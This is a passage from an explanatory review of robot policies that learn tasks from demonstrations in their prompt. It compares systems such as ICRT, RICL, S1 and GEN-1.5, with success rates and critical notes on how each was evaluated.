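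ICRT's error on the new drawings was 5.07 pixels, compared with BPP's 3.43. When Patel and colleagues gave BPP a decoder that predicts actions directly, as ICRT does, its error rose to 4.84. The diffusion decoder therefore accounts for 1.41 of the 1.64-pixel gap between the two policies. The remaining 0.23 is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the separate prompt encoder made little difference to accuracy here. ICRT was faster, taking 6.5 milliseconds per prediction compared with BPP's 49.

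Diffusion is not always the better choice, though. In *ContextFlow*, Ding, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared three decoders in the same policy on new LIBERO tasks. Flow matching succeeded in 73.5% of attempts, direct prediction in 58%, and diffusion in 33.5%, even with five times as much training as the others.

Flow matching also turns noise into actions, but along a straight line. If $\epsilon$ is the noise and $a$ the correct action, the points between them are

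$$a^{s} = (1-s)\,\epsilon + s\,a, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1,$$

and the network learns to predict the velocity $a - \epsilon$ from the current point, the scene and the demonstration. Suppose the right movement is 4 cm and the noise happens to be −1 cm. The velocity is 5, and ten steps of 0.5 lead from −1 to 4. Ding and colleagues started from the weights of π0, an earlier relative of π0.5 that had already trained with flow matching, so the comparison favoured this decoder.

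On four new tasks, ContextFlow averaged 73.5%, level with the 72.5% of a π0 model fine-tuned on one demonstration of each task. π0 given only a sentence scored 44.5%. ContextFlow also received a sentence, but removing it lowered the score by only 9 points, while removing the demonstration's robot states and actions lowered it by 44.5 points. These averages cover only four tasks, and results varied widely between them. ICRT, for example, scored 96% on one task and zero on another.

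ICRT's scores differ so much between laboratories that a success rate means little without its test.

| Test on new tasks | ICRT (%) | Newer policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, real arm | 79.2 | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues, real arm | 35.4 | 65.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, LIBERO | 16.3 | 54.1 |
| Ding and colleagues, LIBERO | 38.5 | 73.5 |
| Ding and colleagues, real two-armed robot | 3.3 | 41.7 |

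The second and third rows come from Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2026). Their real-robot test closely followed the original one, with the same five levels of difficulty and the same half points. The lower score may be due to different objects, a different gripper or less data (825 recordings, compared with 1,098 in Fu and colleagues' main dataset plus those from DROID). The last row covers six tasks, including taking the cap off a pen with two hands, with ten attempts at each.

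### Traces, graphs and forces

Nguyen and colleagues kept ICRT's design but added a visual plan, which they call a reasoning trace, to each step. The trace is a line through five points in the camera image that marks where the gripper will be from the current step to the end of the task. The prompt includes the demonstration's traces, and the policy generates its own trace before it predicts an action. On the real arm, the policy scored 71.7% at poking and 60.0% at pick-and-place. A version that generated its own traces but had none in its prompt scored 51.7% and 40.8%.

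The traces also help separate two kinds of failure. In 20 failed attempts at each of two tasks, the trace led to the wrong object or place 40% to 45% of the time. In the rest, the policy had apparently interpreted the demonstration correctly but missed the grasp, the placement or the poke. Drawing a trace at every step helped on the real arm but hurt in simulation, where the full version scored 33.3% and a variant that skipped the drawing scored 54.1%. Giving the policy two or three demonstrations instead of one brought no clear improvement, whereas language models usually improve with more examples.

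*Instant Policy* (Vosylius and Johns, 2024) represents each moment of the demonstration as a graph whose nodes are points in three-dimensional space, some on the objects and others on the gripper. The edges store relative positions, so the graph records where the gripper was in relation to the objects. Further nodes represent the gripper's future positions. They start in random places, and a diffusion model moves them until they fit the demonstration and the current scene.

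The training data contain hardly any real tasks. A program scatters objects in a simulator, picks random points on or near them, and moves a virtual gripper from point to point, sometimes with an object attached. It then repeats the routine with the objects in other positions. The policy is given some versions as context and trained to predict the actions in another. Vosylius and Johns could generate as many of these routines as they liked, and used the equivalent of about 700,000 recordings.

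With this training alone and two demonstrations in its context, the policy succeeded in 71% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, such as closing a jar or lifting a lid. After extra training on 12 of the tasks, it succeeded in 82% of attempts on the other 12, compared with 31% to 43% for three other designs given the same data. On a real robot arm, after a little extra training on five other tasks, it averaged 88.75% success over 16 everyday tasks. Most of its success disappeared when the demonstration contained only the final state, so the policy needed the steps in between.

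The graph has drawbacks. The policy needs depth cameras and software that separates objects from the background, and it can't use colour. Vosylius and Johns also describe the policy as too imprecise for very tight fits or tasks that depend on delicate contact.

Images and movements can also fail to show how much force a task needs. Light and heavy wiping, for example, look almost the same. In *Contact Trajectory Prompting*, Nie, Zang and colleagues (2026) added readings from force and touch sensors in the fingertips to the demonstration, which their policy uses through cross-attention, much as BPP does. On wiping, turning and insertion tasks with new objects, the policy succeeded in 78.7% of attempts, 13 percentage points more than the best alternative they tested. Changing only the demonstration changed how hard the robot wiped and which way it turned a cap, which is good evidence that the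 prompt controlled the behaviour.

### Is looking something up a form of learning?

*REGENT* shows how well an agent can do by finding the matching moment in a recording and repeating what happened next. The paper's simplest agent, Retrieve and Play, has no trained policy. It works much like the lookup table in Raparthy and colleagues' games, except that it accepts the closest demonstrated state when none matches exactly. Across a range of games and simulated robot tasks, it matched or beat large generalist agents.

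The full REGENT agent combines this copying with a trained transformer:

$$\pi = e^{-10d}\,\pi_{\text{copy}} + \left(1 - e^{-10d}\right)\pi_{\text{network}},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest demonstrated state, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the states are identical, the agent simply copies. At a distance of 0.1 the copied action has a weight of 37%, and at 0.3 only 5%. The transformer matters most where the demonstration has no close match, and adding it improved on copying alone.

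Even when BPP finds the right moment in the demonstration, it has to adjust the recorded movement to the current scene. Suppose the demonstrated stroke runs 5 cm to the right and the board has since turned 30° anticlockwise. The robot must move $5\cos 30° \approx 4.3$ cm to the right and $5\sin 30° = 2.5$ cm up. BPP learned this correction in training, but it got the shape of the new figure only from the prompt. Garg and colleagues' regression network had a similar split between what it learned in training and what it took from the prompt.

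Finding the right moment can be difficult because similar scenes can call for different actions. *When Does Retrieval Help?* (2026), a study of robot models that fetch demonstrations from a library, describes frequent mix-ups between putting a bowl in a cabinet's bottom drawer and putting it on top of the cabinet. Demonstrations of other tasks sometimes helped, but only when the relevant part of the movement also suited the current goal.

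How much a policy learns from its prompt therefore depends on the task. In the sweater test, the policy only had to recognise one of three folds it already knew. In the tabletop tests, it had to combine familiar actions in a new way, which is Huang and colleagues' intermediate case. The drawings are the best candidate for task learning, because the policy had never seen the figures and could not assemble them from a short list of known actions. But Pan and colleagues' caveat about language models applies here, since one could describe "trace whatever the prompt shows" as a single familiar task with new details.

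Following a recording is also different from extracting a rule. If a demonstration shows a small block going into the third slot of a tray, nothing in it shows where a medium block belongs. Of these tests, an experiment by Vosylius and Johns came closest to requiring the robot to extract a rule. Every demonstration used a different object of the same type, and the robot then had to handle another one. Success rose from 40% with one demonstration to 90% with four, although the policy had never trained on demonstrations with different objects. It had to work out which parts of the objects mattered, and one demonstration was often not enough.

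Entirely new movements remain mostly untested. Ding and colleagues limit their claims to new objects and arrangements within familiar kinds of task. Patel and colleagues propose a benchmark to test whether one demonstration can teach a robot a tabletop movement absent from the training data.

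## Adding demonstrations to models that were not built to use them

ICRT and BPP can follow a recorded demonstration because their developers trained them with demonstrations in the input. Most large models had no such training. Researchers have tried to work around this either by writing robot demonstrations out as text for an ordinary language model, which already learns from examples, or by retraining a vision-language-action model to use demonstrations.

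### Writing a demonstration as numbers

*Keypoint Action Tokens Enable In-Context Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Di Palo and Johns, 2024) gives demonstrations to GPT-4 Turbo without training it further. A camera above the table takes one picture, with depth, before each attempt. DINO, a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary images, computes a list of numbers describing each small patch of the picture. Software then picks ten patches, such as one on a mug's handle, that have a match in every demonstration, and finds the same ten in the new picture. The depth reading is used to convert each patch to a point in space with three coordinates, so the picture is represented by 30 numbers.

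The system also records movement as numbers. Four times a second, it uses nine numbers to record the positions of three imaginary points attached to the gripper, and a tenth to record whether the gripper is open or closed. Using a position and an angle instead would take fewer numbers, but that version did worse, probably because angles don't share a coordinate system with the objects, as points do. Di Palo and Johns told the model to act as a "pattern generator machine" and never mentioned robots.

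RoboPrompt, the method in *In-Context Learning Enables Robot Action Prediction in LLMs* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses shorter sequences. It lists each object's name and position, and on the real robot also its orientation. It keeps only the moments when the arm almost stops or the gripper opens or closes, which cuts a recording from over 200 frames to between 5 and 15. It also rounds every position to one of 100 steps along each axis and every angle to the nearest 5°.

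Here is an invented prompt in this style, without rotations, for putting a block into a box. Each action is a target position followed by 1 for an open gripper or 0 for a closed one.

```
block [20,40,5], box [70,30,5] > [20,40,5,1], [20,40,5,0], [20,40,30,0], [70,30,30,0], [70,30,30,1]
block [35,60,5], box [80,50,5] > [35,60,5,1], [35,60,5,0], [35,60,30,0], [80,50,30,0], [80,50,30,1]
block [50,25,5], box [75,65,5] >
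```

The natural continuation is [50,25,5,1], [50,25,5,0], [50,25,30,0], [75,65,30,0], [75,65,30,1]. The gripper goes to the block, closes, rises, crosses to the box and opens. A model can produce this by copying the two objects' coordinates into the right places and repeating the height of 30. A mug is harder because the gripper has to reach a handle off to one side, and the model must work out from the examples how that offset changes as the mug turns.

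### What ten demonstrations achieve

Di Palo and Johns tested nine tasks on a real arm, with ten demonstrations and ten attempts for each. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 68% of attempts. It did best at wiping a plate, straightening a T-shaped block and placing fruit in a bowl (80% each), and worst at inserting a coffee capsule and closing the lid (40%). A diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations, with images as input, succeeded in 10%.

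Most of that gap comes from which numbers each method received as input. When given the same points as GPT-4 Turbo, the diffusion policy succeeded in 59% of attempts and a simple network in 50%. GPT-4 Turbo's 68% is only eight more successes than the diffusion policy over 90 attempts, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 Turbo's clearer advantage is that it can start at once, while the other methods needed about ten minutes of training per task. With 40 demonstrations, the diffusion policy overtook it on some tasks.

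RoboPrompt, also with GPT-4 Turbo and ten examples, averaged 51.8% on 16 simulated tasks. It succeeded in 86% of attempts on eight of the tasks, including closing a jar and turning a tap, but in 17.5% on the other eight, and it never managed to hang a cup on a holder. RoboPrompt gives the model a single position for each object, with no information about the object's shape, and Yin and colleagues suggest this is why it did badly at putting things in a safe or a cupboard. RVT-2, a policy trained on many more demonstrations, averages 87% over the same 16 tasks when calculated from the individual scores, although the paper's text gives 81.4%.

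On a real arm, RoboPrompt succeeded in an average of 73% of attempts over six tasks, ranging from 90% at stacking cubes to 50% at both closing a laptop and unplugging its cable. It succeeded in 80% of attempts at a task where every example showed the robot pressing a single button, but the test instruction listed up to six buttons to press in order. This task is close to Huang and colleagues' intermediate case, in which a robot combines familiar parts, although here an instruction in plain English gave the order.

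The choice of language model also matters. On the simulated tasks, success ranged from 28.3% with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 to 56.3% with GPT-4o. Qwen2 reached 48.8% with only 7 billion weights, so size does not explain all of the difference.

### Two arms and a newer model

Palma, Spinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Bimanual Robot Manipulation via Multi-Agent In-Context Learning*, used GPT-5-mini to apply the same idea to two-armed robots. Their system plans one arm's whole movement, then adds that plan to the prompt for the other arm. They tested it on 13 simulated tasks, with 300 attempts at each.

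| Method, with ten demonstrations per task | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, second arm planned after the first | 70.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, each arm planned separately | 64.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, both arms planned together | 60.6 |
| XGBoost, fitted to the same coordinates | 49.1 |
| GPT-5-mini with keypoints, better of two versions | 20.3 |
| GPT-5-mini with camera images | 13.4 |

XGBoost, the tree-learning program that Garg and colleagues compared with their transformers, is a useful control here because it learns only from the ten demonstrations. It does almost as well as GPT-5-mini at pushing a box (97.3% against 99.0%), so that task needs little more than fitting a curve through ten examples. At handing an object from one arm to the other, XGBoost scores 37.0% against GPT-5-mini's 94.3%. The language model evidently does something beyond simple curve-fitting on the harder tasks,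 though the comparison doesn't show what.

The method depends on accurate coordinates. In simulation, Palma and colleagues used the simulator's outlines to separate the objects. On a real two-armed robot, where software had to estimate the positions, the system succeeded in 16 of 30 attempts over three tasks. It also has trouble with fine work, such as sliding a gripper under a laptop (29.0% success) or straightening a rope (34.3%). Halving the grid's steps from about a centimetre raised the average success rate on the four weakest tasks only from 36.5% to 39.3%.

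Extra text in the prompt often reduced performance. Adding each object's orientation lowered the average to 65.2%, because the estimated angles were inconsistent across demonstrations. Letting GPT-5-mini revise both plans in a conversation lowered it to 57.5%, and success at the handover fell from 94.3% to 15.0%. The revised plans often closed the gripper too early or mixed up the two arms' coordinates.

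### GPT-6 Astra with a robot's recordings

A more capable model may not need someone to reduce the scene to coordinates. Cheng, Yi and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to real robots (*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, 2026). The model receives camera images and a demonstration, then requests one movement or a short series. Software checks that the arm can reach the target, carries out the request and returns new images. GPT-6 Astra can therefore correct itself as it goes, whereas RoboPrompt normally plans everything from the first image.

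Cheng and colleagues compared three conditions, with three attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts to unscrew a bottle cap without a demonstration. It succeeded twice with selected frames from a video of the robot doing the task, and all three times when the prompt also listed the robot's recorded poses and commands. If the demonstration made no difference, three successes in the six attempts across the first and last conditions would all fall in the last condition only one time in 20. For unplugging and reinserting a plug, the results table lists no successes in the first two conditions and two out of three with the recorded poses and commands, but the text gives zero for all three conditions.

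GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in six other tasks, where its context included a goal image, a record of its own actions or a person's moves. But the tests didn't include runs without that context, so they can't show that the context helped.

The failures were mostly physical. The model often attempted the right action but placed the gripper imprecisely, and the two arms repeatedly collided. It was also slow, averaging 18 minutes per attempt at the bottle cap when given the full demonstration.

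### Why robot models ignore demonstrations

Vision-language-action models are fast enough to control an arm directly, but their usual training gives them little reason to consult a demonstration. At each step, such a model sees camera images $I$, the robot's state $s$ and an instruction $x$, and learns to predict the expert's action $a$. Suppose its developers also put a demonstration $C$ in the input. If the instruction and the scene already identify the task, then

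$$p(a \mid I, s, x, C) \approx p(a \mid I, s, x),$$

and a model that ignores $C$ can predict the action about as well as one that reads it.

For example, the instruction "pick up the duck" is enough on its own when training has included many ducks. A demonstration would help with an object the model has never encountered, but the model did not learn to use one during training. Fu and colleagues had the same problem with the DROID recordings. Web text is different because it is full of lists and repeated formats in which earlier items help to predict later ones.

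### How RICL retrieves and copies

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tried to add in-context learning to an already trained model in *RICL*, short for "re-training for in-context learning". They started from π0-FAST-DROID, a vision-language-action model built on a 3-billion-weight language model. π0-FAST-DROID turns actions into tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model does with words. Its developers had trained it on a large collection of robot recordings and then on DROID.

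To teach the retrained model a new task, a person steers the arm through it about 20 times. Each time RICL needs an action, it uses DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, to compare the current picture from one camera with every picture from that camera in the recordings of these runs. It puts only the four most similar moments into the context, before the current observation and with the most similar first, so the context changes as the robot moves. Each moment consists of three camera images, the robot's state, the instruction and the next 15 actions, which cover one second.

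The closest moment also affects the output directly. RICL uses REGENT's mixing rule, which gives copying less weight as the distance to the closest moment grows, but applies it to each action token. It measures that distance between the two pictures' DINOv2 descriptions.

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.2 to the token from the closest moment and 0.7 to another token. At a distance of 0.1, copying has a weight of 0.37, so the copied token becomes the more likely one, with a probability of 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.2 ≈ 0.49 against 0.44. At a distance of 0.3, the other token is still more likely, at 0.67 against 0.24. Sridhar and colleagues don't report typical distances, so one can't tell from the rule how often the robot was simply copying.

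The retraining used only 400 demonstrations, 20 for each of 20 tasks. Ten of the tasks were moving an object to the left or right, six were putting something in a bowl, and the other four were similar, such as pouring out a mug. For each moment in a demonstration, the researchers retrieved four similar moments from the other 19 demonstrations of that task and trained the model to predict the action. They changed the weights of the language model but not the image encoder, and kept all the weights fixed for new tasks.

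### RICL against the original model

Sridhar and colleagues tested both models on eight tasks, with ten attempts at each. The original model completed two of its 80 attempts (2.5%), and the RICL model completed 25 of its 80 (31.25%). The paper shows success rates for individual tasks only in a chart, but it also describes typical or selected attempts.

| Task | Original model | RICL model |
|---|---|---|
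| Put a Poké Ball in a tray | Picked up a toy duck | Moved the ball |
| Move an idli plate (a tray with hollows for rice cakes) | Moved the apple lying on it | Pushed the plate |
| Drag a squeegee | Moved the duck, or could not grasp the squeegee | Half lifted and half dragged it |
| Push down a toaster's lever | Wandered | Pushed it |
| Open the door of a bottom shelf | Wandered | Opened it |
| Put a bagel in a toaster | Wandered | Almost finished, then dropped it |

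The other two tasks repeated the plate and the squeegee at a kitchen sink, with the cameras in new positions.

The RICL model reached an early stage of the task in up to 84% of attempts, compared with 21% for the original. It was much better at finding the right object than at completing the task. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that with RICL the model rarely learns anything far beyond what it could already nearly do, and that it did not learn a tennis forehand.

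The same 20 demonstrations can instead be used for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on them, the original model succeeded in 31.67% of attempts, which Sridhar and colleagues describe as comparable to RICL's 31.25% without fine-tuning. But ten attempts at each of eight tasks can't produce 31.67%, while 19 successes in 60 attempts would, so it seems that the fine-tuning average covers only six tasks and the two figures are not directly comparable. Fine-tuning the RICL model, which still retrieved demonstrations, gave 61.67%, the best result in the paper, but this also required new weights for each task.

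### How much is copying?

Sridhar and colleagues tested Retrieve and Play, the method from *REGENT* that copies the action from the closest moment, on the three simplest tasks. Its success rates were so low that they left it out of the harder tasks. Copying alone therefore can't explain RICL's results.

In all 20 demonstrations with the idli plate, the gripper dipped into the plate's hollows and dragged it. The RICL model sometimes closed its gripper and pushed the plate from the side instead, which none of the recordings it could retrieve showed. This movement must already have been in its weights, and the demonstrations helped it apply the movement to the plate rather than the apple. This is good evidence against copying, but it looks more like task recognition than task learning.

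The extra training might also have helped by itself, since the RICL model was trained on 400 recordings from the same laboratory's robot and the original model was not. One of the paper's tests makes this unlikely to be the main cause. With only five demonstrations of the plate task to retrieve from, the RICL model began to behave like the original and in one attempt moved the apple. It needed at least ten demonstrations. A stricter control would give the RICL model irrelevant demonstrations on all eight new tasks. Sridhar and colleagues did this only on three familiar tasks, where the RICL model succeeded in 80% of attempts, the same as the original.

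*When Does Retrieval Help?* comes closer to that control because it removes the copying step and changes only which demonstrations the model receives. A RICL model retrained for the LIBERO simulator succeeded in 40.0% of attempts when given the four most similar moments and in 26.0% when given four random ones. Only about 4% of the random moments came from the right task. So relevant demonstrations can help even without the copying step. However, the 14-point gain varied a lot between the 25 tasks, and a 95% interval that accounts for this variation runs from −0.4 to 28.8 points.

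The 26.0% probably comes mostly from the weights. The model started from a version of π0-FAST already adapted to LIBERO, and the researchers left out any task on which it failed ten times in a row. They did not run the model without demonstrations or with the copying step restored, so nobody yet knows exactly how much of RICL's gain comes from each source.

In the same experiments, retrieval was less accurate when the robot was acting on its own. When the current picture came from an expert's recording, 87% of the retrieved moments belonged to the right task, compared with 52% when it came from the robot's own attempts. Retrieval therefore gives worse examples to a robot that has drifted off course and needs good ones.

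### Making retrieved demonstrations count

RICL's retraining does not carry over easily to a different robot. Palma and colleagues ran two copies of it, one for each arm, on their 13 simulated tasks, and it scored 20.2%, against 70.5% for GPT-5-mini. They had not retrained it for the simulator or for two arms, and it had to work from images instead of ready-made coordinates, so the result is weak evidence about which approach is better in general.

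Later systems try to make the model rely more on what it retrieves. *RA-VLA* (2026) adds a penalty during training unless the model predicts actions better with a relevant piece of demonstration than with an irrelevant one. In its simplest form, such a penalty is

$$\max(0,\; m + E_{\text{relevant}} - E_{\text{irrelevant}}),$$

where each $E$ is the prediction error and $m$ is the required margin. If the model ignores its context, the two errors are equal and it pays the full $m$. This removes the shortcut that ordinary training leaves open. The developers report success on tasks they had kept entirely out of training.

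*ICI-VLA* (2026) uses a planner to split the instruction into steps, then retrieves a short piece of demonstration that fits the current step. Its test recordings are new, but the tasks and objects in them may also appear in the training data, so its scores can't show that it learns new tasks.

A model can fail even when the demonstrations it retrieves are relevant, according to *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system estimates how uncertain the model is about its next actions and asks a person for help when the risk of failure is too high. It then adds the person's corrections to its library, which gradually fills with examples from situations where the robot gets stuck.

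## Robots prompted with a human video: S1, GEN-1.5 and RoboTTT

Most of the demonstrations described so far recorded the movements of a robot or a handheld gripper. Filming a person doing the task by hand is easier, but the video contains no robot actions, and fingers move in ways a gripper can't copy. Three systems that appeared in July and August 2026 can still work from such a video, at least in some cases: S1 from Skild AI, GEN-1.5 from its competitor Generalist AI, and RoboTTT from a group at NVIDIA, Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin.

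### How S1 learns to need the demonstration

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (August 2026) outlines the training and leaves the details for later posts. Every training episode specifies its task only through a demonstration, and the policy must predict the robot's actions. The demonstration may show a different scene, camera angle or embodiment from the robot's. To predict well, the policy must infer what the demonstrator intended, which objects in its own scene play the same roles as those in the demonstration, and how far the task has progressed.

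Unlike ordinary vision-language-action models, S1 is trained without any instruction that could make the demonstration unnecessary. A robot in front of a mug, a sponge and a plant, for example, could wash the mug, wipe the table or water the plant, and it can learn which to do only from the video. The method depends on having many ambiguous scenes like this, and Skild AI relies on a wide variety of tasks to provide them.

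No single kind of data is ideal by the company's own assessment, so it collects four:

| Source | Similarity to the robot | Diversity | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People steering a robot | High | Low | Low |
| Handheld grippers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| First-person human video | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

A later post, Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), describes models like S1 as capped at human capability because they learn from human data.

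### Potting a plant

Skild AI filmed S1 doing four tasks that were not in its training: potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. The tasks took up to ten minutes and dozens of steps, and S1 was prompted with a single demonstration for each. Some steps needed movements the company calls completely novel, such as digging a hole in soil, pressing a coffee filter into a funnel and flipping a pancake.

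For the first job, the soil, pot, watering can and plant arrived at the office at 8:54 one evening. Recording began at 9:16, when the scene was ready. By 9:22 there was one video, filmed from the demonstrator's viewpoint, and S1 started the task at 9:27. The 11 minutes that Skild AI reports therefore run from the start of the recording to the robot's first move, and don't include the potting. The usual approach would have taken hours of steering the robot, followed by a training run. The post gives no success rates for individual jobs, so the films are evidence that S1 can do them, but not of how often it succeeds.

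### Sentences or demonstrations, from 1,000 to 100,000 hours

To measure what the demonstrations contribute, Skild AI trained some policies to take demonstrations as prompts and others to take sentences. Both kinds used the same data and amount of computation, and their architectures differed only in how they encoded the prompt. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 hours of recordings.

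On tasks seen in training, the language-prompted policy scored 53% at 1,000 hours, against 43% for the policy prompted with a demonstration. Skild AI's explanation is that a sentence is compact, whereas a video contains many details that a policy can overfit to when it has few examples. The three-task sweater-folding test by Patel and colleagues had a similar result and explanation. With more data, demonstrations overtook sentences on seen tasks, but the gain was moderate. The difference was very large on unseen tasks, where the demonstration-prompted policy scored 66% at 100,000 hours and the language-prompted one 9%.

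These figures are average success rates per step. When the robot failed a step, a person corrected the failure so that it could attempt the next one. Without this help, a policy that dropped the pot early on would get no credit for later steps, and the comparison would mostly reflect the first few steps. But the 66% is not the share of tasks the robot can finish alone. If each step succeeded independently 66% of the time, the robot would complete about 13% of five-step tasks and under 2% of ten-step tasks. These numbers only illustrate how much the two measures can differ, because real steps are not independent and S1 often retries after a mistake.

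The 9% also depends on how detailed the instructions were, which Skild AI does not report. In the simulated tabletop tests by Patel and colleagues, where the sentence named every step, demonstrations had a much smaller lead on new tasks. A short sentence would be a weak baseline for a task with dozens of steps, although even a full list of steps doesn't show a robot how to flip a pancake.

Fine-tuning can close the gap, but it needs much more data. Skild AI fine-tuned the language-prompted policy on the unseen tasks, using between 1 and 2,000 recordings of people steering the robot. It needed about 380 to match the 66% that the other policy achieved with one demonstration in its prompt (the company interpolated this number between measured points). At a minute each, those recordings would take more than six hours. With 2,000 recordings the fine-tuned policy reached 86%, so fine-tuning is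 still the better choice when a task matters enough to justify the work.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Entangle*, show in more detail how prompting with human videos improves with data. They trained a world-action model, which predicts future camera images together with the actions, on robot recordings paired with matching human videos. People re-enacted the robot's movements in time with it for about 5,300 recordings, and a video generator replaced the robot's arms with human ones for another 16,000. Trained on all the pairs, the model averaged 83.5 out of 100 on six new tasks on a real robot, with its weights fixed. Trained on a tenth of the pairs for the same number of steps, it averaged 40.8. A tenth to a quarter of the data was enough for choosing the right objects, order and destination, but wringing a towel or following a demonstrated route took at least half.

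Xiang and colleagues also trained a version that never received a human video. It succeeded in 46.2% of attempts on seven new simulated tasks, compared with 69.5% for the full model. It did slightly better than the full model at putting bread in a basket (92.7% vs. 90.3%), where the task is obvious from the scene, but far worse at stacking three blocks (2.3% vs. 70.3%). How much a video helps depends heavily on how clear the task already is from the scene, which may be another reason for the wide gap in Skild AI's unseen tasks.

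### Moved objects, substitutes and the other arm

Skild AI tested its policies on five levels of change to the scene, starting with no change at level 1. At level 2 it moved the objects by 15 cm and turned them by 30°, and at level 3 it increased these to 30 cm and 45°. At level 4 it replaced the objects with different ones that have the same uses, and raised or lowered them by about 15 cm. At level 5 it arranged the scene so that the robot had to do half of its actions with the opposite arm.

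One test used a familiar task whose recordings varied little, and made the scene differ from the training conditions. At level 5, success fell up to three times as much for the language-prompted policy as for the policy prompted with a demonstration. Another test kept the training conditions the same and made the scene differ from the demonstration. The demonstration-prompted policy coped with displaced and substituted objects, and did much worse only at level 5.

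So the policy could use the opposite arm when a demonstration showed a suitable plan, but had trouble working out that plan when the demonstration showed the other arm. Part of its robustness in the first test came from the demonstrator, who had already decided what each arm should do.

### When to depart from a demonstration

S1 does not copy everything in its prompt. In one video, the demonstrator drops an egg too early and makes a mess, but S1 does the same step with a controlled movement. In another, a person waters a plant with a watering can. S1 has only a cup of water, so it uses the cup. In a third, someone fills a glass with juice. S1's glass is already nearly full, so S1 only tops it up. Skild AI says that S1 treats the demonstration as "a specification of the goal, not a trajectory to reproduce".

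These are selected examples, and a simpler explanation for the egg example is that S1 may have defaulted to the usual way of handling objects, since its training recordings presumably contain many more careful movements than dropped eggs. That default would be a mistake if the demonstrator had done something unusual on purpose, such as holding a mug by the rim because its handle was cracked.

A departure from the video is desirable when it serves the goal and changes only accidental details, but one video doesn't show which details are accidental. Huang and colleagues point out that a robot can put an object in the right place and still violate a requirement to hold it by the handle.

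The *Entangle* experiments include cases where close copying helped and others where it hurt. Xiang and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes the policy towards the recording paired with its video and away from other recordings of the same task:

$$-\log \frac{e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance between the predicted actions and the paired recording, the sum covers all the recordings of that task in the training batch, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in distance affect the penalty. Suppose one recording passes to the left of an obstacle and another to the right, with $\tau = 1$. A prediction halfway between the two is equally far from both, so its penalty is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A prediction that matches the paired recording exactly and is at a distance of 4 from the other has a penalty of about 0.02.

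Without this penalty, the robot drifted towards an average path and hit the obstacle, scoring 20 on that task instead of 62. In a single run with a picture frame, the policy trained with the penalty steadied the frame with one gripper while wiping with the other, as in the video. The policy trained without it let go early. But when the video showed a person swinging a cloth in a circle and tossing it, the policy trained with the penalty copied the wrist movement more closely and failed to throw the cloth, while the other policy copied the movement loosely and threw it.

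Xiang and colleagues also showed the robot a video of a person passing a pen from one hand to the other and putting it in a holder, then gave the robot an empty table. It mimed the whole handover. They take this as evidence that the policy follows its video. That is a fair reading, but a useful robot would stop if the pen were missing.

More demonstrations can show which details matter if the incidental details vary between them, as the objects did in Vosylius and Johns's experiment. A short spoken or written correction could also show this, though S1's post doesn't describe a prompt that combines video with language.

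### GEN-1.5 and an ability nobody trained for

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes a model that can follow a demonstration, though its developers did nothing to teach it this skill. GEN-1.5 had trained for over eight months on continuous stretches of physical activity from homes, warehouses, factories and other places. Its context holds 30 seconds of video and other sensor readings. An operator inserts a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot's current observations fill the rest. The context therefore jumps from the demonstration to the present scene, which never happened in training.

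Most of these prompts are recordings from a pair of handheld grippers or from the robot itself. Unlike ordinary human videos, they include actions. Generalist AI says demonstrations with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras work "in some cases" but gives no success rate. Recordings from a simulator also worked as prompts, although GEN-1.5's pretraining contained no simulated data.

GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts with one demonstration, across ten short tasks that included opening zips, twisting lids off jars and taking money out of a wallet. This figure can't be compared with S1's 66%, which counts steps and includes human help. GEN-1.5 can also take two demonstrations in its context together. Given separate recordings of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence, with connecting movements that neither recording contained.

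Fine-tuning raised the average to 83%, using ten training updates on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. The tasks were short, but this result suggests that the number of episodes fine-tuning needs to match prompting is not always Skild AI's 380. It depends on the task and on how quickly the fine-tuned model learns.

The ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist AI concludes that they slightly rearrange existing knowledge, and compares both fast methods to reminding the model of something it nearly knows, which is close to a definition of task recognition. The company did not deliberately put the test tasks into the training data, but it chose them without regard to what the data contained, so some may have been familiar. The post also reports no success rate without a prompt, and a robot facing a closed pouch may well try to unzip it whatever is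 in its context.

Lightly fine-tuned versions of GEN-1.5 also improvise. After training on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, one used a banana as the brush, and another removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl. Models fine-tuned only to put one block in one bowl sometimes sorted several blocks by colour or category. Removing the paper helped with the assigned task, whereas sorting was a different task that nobody had requested.

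Generalist AI offers two guesses about why GEN-1.5 can follow a prompt. The first is that physical work may have the same statistics that led Chan and colleagues' networks to use their context. The second is that work is repetitive. Someone who packs one box usually packs another, so the first ten seconds of a recording help to predict the next ten. If that is right, GEN-1.5's data contained something like demonstrations without anyone adding them, as web text did for GPT-3. Training the same model on recordings without repetitions could test this, but nobody has published such an experiment.

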